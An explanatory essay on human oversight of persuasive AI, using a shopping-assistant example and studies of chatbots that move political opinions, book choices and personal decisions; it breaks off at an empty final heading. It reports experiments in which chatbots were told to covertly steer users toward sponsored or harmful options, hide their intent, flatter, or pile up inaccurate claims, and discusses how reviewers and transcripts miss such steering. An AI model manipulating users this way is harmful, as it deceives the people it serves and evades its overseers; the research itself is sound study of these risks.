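# Human oversight of persuasive AI systems and user autonomy

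## What persuasion, manipulation, autonomy and human oversight mean

Human oversight of persuasive AI means that people monitor AI systems that can change what users believe or do, and intervene to reduce the risk of unfair influence. These systems are mostly chatbots and other assistants built on large language models, which people now ask for advice on purchases, health, money and politics. They can change someone's mind with good reasons, or by means that the person does not notice or would object to if they did. Oversight includes testing before release, staff review of conversations, warnings to users, and prompts that make users stop and think. The vocabulary comes from philosophy, law and the study of automation, and writers in these fields sometimes use different words for the same thing.

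Suppose Ruth asks a shopping assistant to help her choose a vacuum cleaner for a small flat with wooden floors. A manufacturer pays the assistant's operator for every sale of one model, the Alto, and the operator has set up the assistant to promote it. Whether anything is wrong with this depends on how the assistant promotes the Alto.

### Ways to sell a vacuum cleaner

Persuasion, the broadest term, covers any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication, fair or unfair. Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. In this version the assistant discloses the commission, gives the Alto's price and noise level, links to independent tests, and points out that a cheaper rival does just as well on bare floors. If Ruth still buys the Alto, the case for it has survived her scrutiny. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*,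 a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), makes this a condition of rational persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the person should authentically endorse the new belief. A commission does not rule out rational persuasion, since a paid adviser can give honest reasons.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or hiding a purpose. Suppose the assistant now doesn't mention the commission and poses as a neutral adviser. It shows Ruth an extremely expensive machine first, so that the Alto looks cheap, and mentions that most buyers choose the Alto. This is manipulation even if every sentence is true. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbot dialogues, lists hiding an intent to upsell behind a stated intent to help as one mark of manipulation.

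Deception means deliberately causing false beliefs, as when an AI assistant promises a five-year guarantee on a product whose guarantee lasts two. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. So does *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which notes that the victim of a lie may reason well from a false premise. *Autonomy and the social dilemma of online manipulative behavior* (Botes, 2022) gives scarcity warnings as an example of manipulation, but these are not always deceptive. "Only two left" is a lie if the warehouse is full. If it is true, it may still rush a buyer into deciding without thinking it through, and theories differ on whether that is manipulation.

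Coercion narrows a person's options until going along is the only reasonable one. Suppose the assistant also handles refunds, and withholds a large sum the shop owes Ruth until she orders the Alto. She knows what is happening. Botes would extend the term to pop-up adverts that make a website so frustrating that visitors give in, which seems too broad. Kligman and Culver, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), reserve coercion for incentives so strong that nobody could expect a rational person to resist them, and a visitor can usually leave a website. The pop-up does apply pressure, and many philosophers class pressure short of coercion as manipulation.

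Nudging changes the setting of a choice without removing any option, as when the assistant puts the Alto at the top of its list. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of the nudge, argued that designers cannot avoid influencing choices and might as well influence them for the better. The encyclopedia entry responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors still does something wrong. Likewise, the assistant has to put something at the top of its list, but that does not excuse taking payment for the place. Susser and colleagues judge nudges case by case. They accept nutrition labels, which help people reflect. They call placing healthy food at eye level plausibly manipulative because it works outside awareness, though they allow that it may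 still be justified. By their test, an unmarked paid slot looks manipulative, and labelling it "sponsored" makes it look much less so. A dark pattern is a design or conversational tactic that steers users against their own interests, such as a free trial that rolls over into a paid subscription.

### What makes influence manipulative

Hidden purposes and exploited biases are examples of manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what these examples have in common. The disagreement matters in practice because what an overseer should check depends on the theory.

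Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, in a way the person is unaware of and could not easily discover. The commission that was not disclosed to Ruth fits this definition well. On their theory, concealment matters because people can usually allow for the influences around them if they know about them. Had Ruth known about the commission, she could have discounted the recommendation. An overseer who accepts this theory will ask what the user knows and will tend to favor disclosure as the remedy.

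This theory has difficulty explaining open manipulation, of which Klenk (2021) collects several cases in *(Online) manipulation*. A father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She cancels the trip out of guilt, though his tactic is obvious. Zaire, an expert in online marketing, notices the baby-product adverts that follow her as she nears thirty. She knows exactly how the targeting works but still begins to have doubts about not having children. The shopping equivalent would be an assistant that discloses its commission at the start and then keeps generating messages saying it will feel let down if Ruth picks the rival.

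Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are usually failed attempts at concealment. That may be true of a clumsy salesman, but it does not fit another of Klenk's cases, in which a worker drinks in front of a rival for promotion, a recovering alcoholic, and makes no secret of hoping the rival will relapse. Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence theory, a trick is no longer manipulation if the buyer sees through it. Whether the salesman is guilty would then depend on how alert the buyer is, and buyers would seem to acquire a duty to be alert. This objection is somewhat overstated, since Susser and colleagues distinguish attempting to manipulate from succeeding. But it leads Klenk to a more convincing practical warning, that governments that think of manipulation as concealment will find it easier to educate the public than to restrain the firms.

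Robert Noggle looks instead at what happens in the target's mind. In a 1996 paper described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice, so a chatbot can mislead without saying anything false. For example, the assistant might spend ten messages on the Alto's carpet brush even though Ruth has no carpets. Akbulut and colleagues use Noggle's phrase "faulty mental state" in their own definition. To apply the idea, an overseer would have to compare what users end up believing and feeling with the facts, but a transcript alone may not show what users believe or feel.

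Nagging is a problem for this theory because Ruth may give in to the twentieth reminder without believing anything false about the Alto or having any inappropriate feelings. Noggle's more recent version, the Mistake Account of 2025, treats giving in as a different kind of mistake, akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. But pressure may not always work like that. Someone who buys a vacuum cleaner to stop the reminders may have sensibly decided that the peace is worth the money.

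Klenk's own proposal focuses on the influencer, who manipulates someone by trying to get them to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method used reveals to them any reasons for it. Klenk's example is the meditation app Headspace. Its push messages are manipulative if the designers would have chosen them even if they had shown users no reason to be mindful, perhaps because the messages keep people using the app. This is so whether or not anyone hid anything. To apply this test in Ruth's case, the overseer would need to examine the operator's objectives. An operator that keeps whichever wording sells the most Altos is careless in Klenk's sense, even if that wording happens to be accurate and relevant.

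Much ordinary commerce and parenting fails that test, because sellers mostly choose whatever approach sells and parents of small children often don't give reasons. Klenk accepts this and denies that manipulation is wrong in itself. That position is consistent, but it makes the label "manipulation" less useful to staff who must decide which conversations to stop.

Defining manipulation as carelessness has an advantage for software, because it does not require anyone to have planned a trick. The encyclopedia entry imagines an algorithm that tries out many versions of a page and keeps the ones that raise sales. It could easily settle on tactics that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One might conclude that no manipulation took place, that manipulation never required intent, or that machines manipulate only in a loose sense. One might also blame the designers for taking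 too little care to prevent it. This last answer seems best for oversight, because it identifies someone who could have acted differently.

Some philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, think no set of conditions will capture every case of manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests a more practical approach, which is to name the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. People who review chatbot conversations probably have to work this way whichever theory is right.

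### Harm to the decision and harm from it

Suppose the assistant hides its commission, plays on Ruth's worries about dust mites and sells her the Alto, which turns out to be the best machine for her flat. Akbulut and colleagues would class this as process harm without outcome harm. Process harm is harm to the person's deliberation, and in their view manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. Susser and colleagues also locate the fundamental harm in the process. They argue that even well-meant manipulation leaves people unable to understand why they acted as they did, though a large enough benefit may outweigh that.

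Some philosophers think the process matters less. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, so autonomy has little to do with what is wrong with manipulation. Cohen denies that manipulation is typically bad, because so much of it smooths everyday social life. Sophie Gibert holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. If Gibert is correct, an overseer should focus on the right at stake rather than the sales tactic. In Ruth's case, that might be a right to know who is paying for the advice.

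Akbulut and colleagues use propensity, meaning how often a model uses manipulative tactics, as a proxy for process harm. Their proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, meaning how much a conversation with the model changes beliefs or behaviour compared with a control condition. Efficacy is the looser proxy because it also counts changes produced by honest argument and changes that leave no one worse off. In their experiments, the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict efficacy, so a check that only counts tactics in transcripts may be a poor guide to whether users changed their minds.

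### Autonomy and the problem of endorsement

User autonomy is a user's ability to form beliefs and make choices for reasons the user can examine and endorse. The idea of endorsement owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires about which first-order desires should move one to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want to act on that desire. When he does, he is moved by "a force other than his own", as Frankfurt puts it in a passage quoted in notes from Pomona College. On this account, a person acts freely when the two levels of desire agree. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that later writers adopted his theory as a model of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin held a similar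 view, but by 1988 he required only that people have the capacity to ask whether they identify with their desires, not that they actually do.

Ruth wants the Alto vacuum cleaner. She would presumably prefer to want it because it suits her flat, and would be annoyed to find that she wants it because of a brush she will never use. If she learned everything about the commission and the sales tactics and still wanted the Alto, the choice would be hers in Frankfurt's sense. She does not have to examine her motives this way before every purchase. Susser and colleagues require only that a person could in principle reflect on her motives and endorse them, and they count emotions and convictions as part of that reflection.

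However, manipulation may produce the endorsement itself. Suppose that for a year the assistant has sent Ruth messages describing her as someone who buys quality and never regrets it. On reflection, she now wants to be that person and approves of her desire for the expensive model. The assistant has brought her two levels of desire into full agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) gives a more extreme version, in which brainwashing produces the endorsement. Adding a third level of desire does not help, because one can ask what makes that desire Ruth's own, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt's later replies appealed first to decisive commitment and then to satisfaction, in the sense that the person feels no restlessness or resistance towards her motives. This looks like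 a weak defence against manipulation, since the operator wanted Ruth to be satisfied.

Other philosophers ask where the endorsement came from, or whether the person's motives respond to reasons for and against the act. The historical approach has to separate upbringing and education from indoctrination, which is very hard to do without assuming the idea of autonomy it is meant to explain. The reasons-based approach has trouble explaining Othello. Jealousy keeps him from properly weighing the evidence on which he kills his wife, but he still seems to be the author of what he does. For practical purposes, both approaches still seem better than asking users whether they are happy with their choices, because an overseer can read the history of Ruth's conversations and find out whether she would change her mind if given a good reason.

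Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can fall for manipulation and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy has to test the claim empirically. Botes agrees that people can be manipulated without losing their autonomy, but thinks the link between manipulation and lost autonomy becomes clear when the influence is covert and pulls people away from their own values.

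### Who checks, and when

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, defines human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks to reduce risks sufficiently, typically while the system is running. In practice, people use the term for several jobs that differ in who does the checking and when.

| Who checks | When | What that person could do about Ruth's assistant |
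|---|---|---|
| Tester | Before release | Pose as a customer, look for unfair sales tactics, and have the operator fix or withhold the assistant |
| Approver | Before each output takes effect | Read every recommendation and change or block it |
| Monitor | During conversations | Watch live chats and stop the assistant |
| Complaints reviewer | After a user objects | Read the transcript and arrange a correction or refund |
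| User | Throughout | Question the advice, look elsewhere, close the window |

Strictly, a human in the loop is someone who must approve an output, or can change it, before it takes effect, so only the approver qualifies. Engineers often describe the monitor, who may watch every conversation or a sample, as "on the loop". Testing before release falls outside the seminar's typical case because the system is not yet in use, but testers also look for risks and have some power to act on them. How much checking makes sense depends on the stakes. Few shops would pay someone to approve each sentence an AI system writes about vacuum cleaners. For AI in psychotherapy, one of the seminar's working groups imagined a control room from which staff could watch conversations with patients and step in. For AI that children use, the group suggested that parents might oversee it.

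Whether the user belongs in the table is disputed. Langer and colleagues do not count patients who use mental-health chatbots as oversight personnel, and the EU's AI Act places no duty of oversight on private end-users. At the same seminar, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University described an "everyday oversight" in which users investigate and publicise failures that formal audits miss. The two positions are compatible. Users do catch failures, often by comparing notes with one another, but Ruth has not been trained to guard herself alone in the middle of a persuasive conversation, which is a different task.

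Yet in a conversation like hers, often nobody else is overseeing the AI. The testers finished months ago, no approver is reading along, and she can complain only if she notices something wrong. The central difficulty in overseeing persuasive AI is that the user is the target of the persuasion and often its only overseer. The remote operator in the seminar's example, who supervises a fleet of driverless cars, may be distracted or overloaded, but a faulty car does not impair the operator's judgement. Ruth has to assess the advice with the same judgement that the advice is influencing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the most dangerous manipulation as the kind whose targets do not fully realise how or why their judgement is changing. If that is right, Ruth will have the fewest warning signs in the conversations where she most needs to step back.

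Awareness may not be enough to protect Ruth either. Dries Cuijpers, a supervisor at the Dutch consumer authority, says in the Rathenau Instituut's *Five conclusions about AI and manipulation* that some techniques still work on people who know how they work. Susser and colleagues also think a notice alone is not enough, because the target would still have to understand who is manipulating them, how and why. The operator's staff can find this out more easily, since they can look up the commission agreement and compare Ruth's conversation with thousands of others. But they work for the company that earns the commission, and a reviewer who steers Ruth towards a better vacuum cleaner is also influencing her choice.

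## How far chatbots move beliefs and choices, and what users notice

The protection Ruth needs from her shopping assistant depends on how much a conversation can change what she believes or buys, and on whether she would notice. Researchers have measured both for political opinions, purchases and personal advice. They have good evidence that a chatbot instructed to persuade can shift people's choices, and that most people don't notice the steering. It is less clear how far these findings apply to a real election or an expensive purchase.

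### Measuring a change of mind

Suppose researchers ask a thousand people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agree that Britain should build more nuclear power stations, and the average is 50. Everyone then talks to a chatbot that argues for nuclear power, and the average rises to 60. The chatbot may not have caused the whole rise. Answering the question the first time may have made people think more about it, or a news story may have appeared in the meantime. So researchers randomly assign some participants to a control group, who answer the same questions without the persuasive conversation. If that group's average ends at 53, the chatbot's effect is 7 points rather than 10. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much at the start, but it doesn't stop participants from guessing what the researchers hope to find and changing their answers to match.

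The measured effect also depends on the control group. If the control group didn't talk to the chatbot, the study measures the effect of everything the chatbot did, including making good arguments. Giving the control group an honest assistant instead isolates the effect of the dishonesty, which is closer to what an overseer needs to know.

### Political opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made the first kind of comparison on a large scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, UK adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants could stop after two turns but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, while Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*,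 puts the number at more than 42,000. The figures presumably differ because many people took part more than once.

In the average condition, opinions ended up 9.4 percentage points closer to the chatbot's position than in the control group. Conversation itself seems to matter, since talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

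Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade the user most, and used it to pick the best of at least twelve candidates at every turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. A company that tests its own flagship model for persuasiveness will therefore detect only part of the risk, because outsiders can cheaply build a model that is comparably persuasive.

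Telling the model about the user's views and background added only 0.43 points to its persuasive effect on average, and never more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages customised to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The old fear of adverts that exploit a detailed personal profile looks overstated, at least for political argument.

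Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

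When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. In a nine-minute chat, that leaves about twenty seconds for each, and hardly anyone could check them that quickly. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

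The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model pushed to produce more and more claims probably makes false ones because it runs short of good ones. If so, a fact-checker who removed every false statement would make users better informed but might leave most of the persuasion in place.

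Opinions about candidates are harder to move. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025; discussed in Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025) reports an experiment run before the 2024 presidential election. In it, 2,306 US citizens rated how likely they were to vote for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of them. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of that effect remained a month later. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* describes this as four times the effect of video adverts in the two previous elections. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs found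 a shift of more than 10 points, though fewer people probably had settled views on that issue.

Lin and colleagues also found that using facts was among the most effective of the 27 rhetorical strategies they analysed, and most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But in the United States, Canada and Poland alike, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents, although all were instructed to stick to the facts. A reviewer who read only one side's conversations would miss that imbalance.

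Participants in the study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). They changed their minds anyway, so the influence did not depend on hiding the AI's purpose. This alone is not alarming, because people who are partly convinced by an open advocate may be reasoning well.

### Choosing a book

Ruth's assistant conceals its purpose, and the experiment closest to her situation is Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book that they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Most of the readers did not know that a fifth of the books were "sponsored". The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no better or worse than the rest, and a reader under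 no influence would choose one about 20% of the time.

Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top, and others used a chatbot built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
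| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

The chat format alone made little difference, as the second row shows. When the chatbot had instructions to persuade, the share of people choosing a sponsored book more than doubled. The five models did not differ significantly.

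Only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias or steering, and that fell to 14.6% when the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent. People who did notice were usually right about which books it was pushing; most failures to detect the steering came from not suspecting any. Hiding the intent also made the chatbot less effective, so an operator that hides it to avoid detection loses some sales.

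Salvi and colleagues expected labels to reduce persuasion, but the share of participants who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be chance. This does not show that labels do nothing, because the study was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points and could easily have missed a real effect of five or six. The comparison is also between separate experiments run a few weeks apart. Still, more than half the participants in the labelled version chose a sponsored book after a warning that the chatbot would promote some books.

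The chatbots' tactics may explain why the labels had only a weak effect. The best predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats about the other books and perfunctory descriptions of them. The chatbots also praised sponsored books lavishly, but that praise did not predict users' choices. Ruth can learn from a "Sponsored" label on the Alto that someone has paid to promote it, but not that the assistant has just been unfairly lukewarm about its unlabeled rival. Salvi and colleagues did not vary these tactics experimentally, so the link between tactics and choices is a correlation.

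Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion condition. Salvi and colleagues take the small drop as a sign of genuine conviction. It could equally reflect people's tendency to be satisfied with choices they have already made and to defend them, which makes endorsement a poor test of autonomy.

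### Assistants with harmful aims

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistants could steer people toward harmful choices. The 233 participants worked through imaginary decisions about money, such as which product to buy, or about emotions, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying more than one needs or blaming oneself for the conflict. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three assistants. The first tried to help. The second secretly tried to steer them to a harmful option, and the third did the same with a list of established psychological tactics to draw on.

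In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time with either manipulative assistant. With the helpful assistant, they did so 28% of the time according to the paper's results section and 36% according to its abstract. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but either figure supports the same conclusion. In the emotional scenarios, participants switched about 42% of the time with the manipulative assistants and about 13% with the helpful one. Since the control group also talked to an assistant, the gap reflects the manipulative assistants' hidden aim rather than the effect of taking advice from a chatbot.

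The list of tactics made no detectable difference to how often people switched. An operator therefore needs no expertise in psychology to manipulate users, and an overseer who searches the assistant's instructions for forbidden techniques may find none. The list did make users more suspicious in the financial scenarios, where 29% of those who used the assistant with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the one without it. In the emotional scenarios, under 10% did so for either assistant. More people may have had doubts, since the researchers had not asked about motives. But most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful, including 87% of those who used the one without the list for financial decisions.

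Flattery is especially hard to spot. Powers Health's *Want a bootlicking yes man* (2026) describes a study in which people rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective, but became more convinced that they were in the right after talking to the sycophantic ones. Dan Jurafsky of Stanford, the senior researcher, said that users know chatbots flatter them but do not realise that the flattery is making them more self-centred and dogmatic.

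Noticing a manipulative tactic may not stop people from following a chatbot's advice. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) gave 150 people a chatbot with scripted manipulative messages, and 80% flagged none of the messages. Participants flagged flattery 4% of the time and claims to have human feelings or memories 14% of the time, but they followed the chatbot's recommendation at nearly the same rate in the two cases, 77% and 73%.

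### When people follow advice

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a national trial of 6,474 people, up to 79% of whom followed a chatbot's advice after a single conversation. They attribute this result to *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The November 2025 version of that paper reports a figure of 75%, from a sample of 2,302 people in the UK. The larger numbers probably come from a later version, since the citation lists an additional author. The details below come from the November version.

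In one study, participants spent twenty minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, three quarters said they had followed its advice. In a control group that talked to the chatbot about hobbies, 59.5% also reported following its advice. So the high figure partly reflects how readily people follow suggestions from a friendly conversation, or tell researchers that they did.

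Neither figure measures harm. Someone who follows a suggestion to see a doctor or apologise to a friend may have good reasons for doing so and may be better off. Luettgau and colleagues checked every message with an automated filter, which found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of them and stopped it from reaching anyone. People also do not seem to follow advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly. Changes of belief are not necessarily harmful either, since they include learning something true. In trials with 2,858 people, the UK's AI Security Institute found that conversations with AI increased political knowledge.

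But the advice trial gives some cause for concern, because people followed high-stakes advice (as rated by another AI system) more than 60% of the time, about as readily as trivial advice. If a chatbot gives someone bad advice about leaving a job or stopping a medicine, the seriousness of the step may not make them much more careful. The advice also brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies.

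Personal information also had a larger effect here than in political argument, though still a small one. When GPT-4o had details about the participants, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. In the book experiments, readers more often chose a sponsored book when the chatbot tailored its pitch to them. The difference from political argument makes sense because a good career move depends on the person, while the case for nuclear power is much the same for everyone.

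### Outside the laboratory

All these researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues concede the point. Their most effective conversations were long and dense with information, and it is unclear how many people would sit through one about pensions policy without being paid. Voters also hear from the other side, from friends and from the news, and can close the chat window. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, which is cheaper than the $100 for traditional campaigning, but not dramatically so.

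Even voters who are persuaded may not act differently. Most of the shift in opinion had faded within a month, and Lin and colleagues measured how people said they intended to vote, not how they voted. A ten-point shift in a survey is therefore not evidence of a ten-point swing at the polls. Simon acknowledges that chatbots can change behaviour, citing a preprint in which they did better than experienced campaigners at getting people to give money. But for elections, the sceptics currently have the stronger case.

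The argument from attention is much weaker for advice and shopping, because the user starts the conversation. Ruth went to the assistant with a question and wants to hear the answer. The AI Security Institute found that some voters do the same, with 32% of chatbot users in the UK seeking political information from a chatbot in the week before the 2024 election. An operator that wanted to influence them would already have their attention.

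Ruth would probably be harder to steer than the participants in the book experiments. Only about a third of them preferred their book to a dollar, so most were choosing something they barely valued, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. Ruth is spending her own money on a machine she will use for years, and she can read independent tests, though she may not bother if she trusts the assistant.

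### What a transcript contains

A reviewer who reads Ruth's conversation can see what the assistant told her and check it for false claims, flattery, invented urgency and appeals to guilt. Checking claims is slow, but software can help. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings on a sample agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

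Selective treatment is harder to see. A warning that the rival vacuum cleaner is noisy may be fair, and no single transcript can show that the assistant warns only about machines that carry no commission. Someone who knows which products have sponsors can find the pattern by comparing many conversations. In the book experiments, the persuasive chatbots wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. When they were told to hide their intent, the gap shrank to 29 words, so a reviewer would need more conversations to be sure of it.

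Other influences leave no trace in the conversation. The commission agreement and the operator's instructions to the assistant are in the company's files. If a second model chose each reply from a dozen candidates as the most likely to make a sale, the transcript contains only the chosen replies. An overseer has to ask for these records or for the right to test the system directly.

The operator also can't tell from the transcript how the conversation affected Ruth. Even if she thanks the assistant and buys the Alto, she might have bought it anyway. To learn how much difference the assistant made, the operator would have to compare buyers like her with similar buyers who used an assistant that earned no commission.

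## What a human in the loop achieves and fails to achieve

Suppose the company behind Ruth's shopping assistant hires Tom to review its conversations and stop unfair selling. Whether this protects Ruth depends on what Tom can see and do, and on how well people supervise machines. Researchers have studied such supervision for decades in cockpits, hospitals and government offices. They found that reviewers often approve wrong answers they could have caught, though in some workplaces they correct the machine well. Most of the evidence comes from systems that issue a score or a diagnosis without arguing for it, so a reviewer of a persuasive chatbot may face further difficulties.

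### Four conditions for effective review

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that reviewers can reliably reduce risks only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Langer and colleagues list the same four conditions in their report on a Dagstuhl seminar.

Causal power means that Tom can change what happens. If he can flag a conversation but the sales team ignores his flags, he doesn't have it. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of flagging a pseudo-option and compare it to a stop button that doesn't work. If Tom reads the chat a day after Ruth has paid, he needs the authority to cancel the sale to change the outcome.

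Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. Tom may read every word the assistant writes, but without the list of commissions he can't tell that it criticises only the machines that earn the company nothing.

Self-control here means being able to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. By the end of a shift of 300 nearly identical chats, Tom may have the right files open and the power to intervene, and still not take in what he is reading.

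Tom has fitting intentions if he wants to reduce the risk. He might not if his bonus rose with sales of the Alto. Paperwork can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report each time they overrule a system may let doubtful outputs through, although having to explain themselves may make them more careful.

Sterz and colleagues' theory is hard to test because they define an effective reviewer as one who meets all four conditions. If Tom misses a bad conversation, one can always conclude that he lacked access or attention. The conditions are more useful as a checklist for finding out what went wrong, and they also help in assigning blame. On this account, people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had the power, knowledge and self-control to affect it, so a company that withholds the commission list from Tom can't fairly blame him for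 what he missed. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) call people who take the blame for failures that others shaped "moral crumple zones".

### Following a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead people to act on a false alarm or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

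In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of a purported AI system. For each image, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
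|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The researchers simulated the AI and chose how often it would be wrong, so these figures show how radiologists respond to an error, not how often errors would harm patients. Diagnostic Imaging points out that the researchers also did not test the radiologists without AI, so some of the 12 images may have been difficult even without a wrong suggestion.

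*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares how inexperienced and very experienced readers assess scans of blood vessels in the brain. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 when the AI raised a false alarm on the same scans. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions. With only nine readers, the study can't establish that experts are immune to automation bias, but it suggests that expertise protects people more in some tasks than in others.

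Reviewers may also look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the share of cancers radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time looking at those cases. If Tom uses a filter that marks most conversations as safe, he will probably skim those conversations and miss whatever the filter missed.

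### Overseeing a biased adviser

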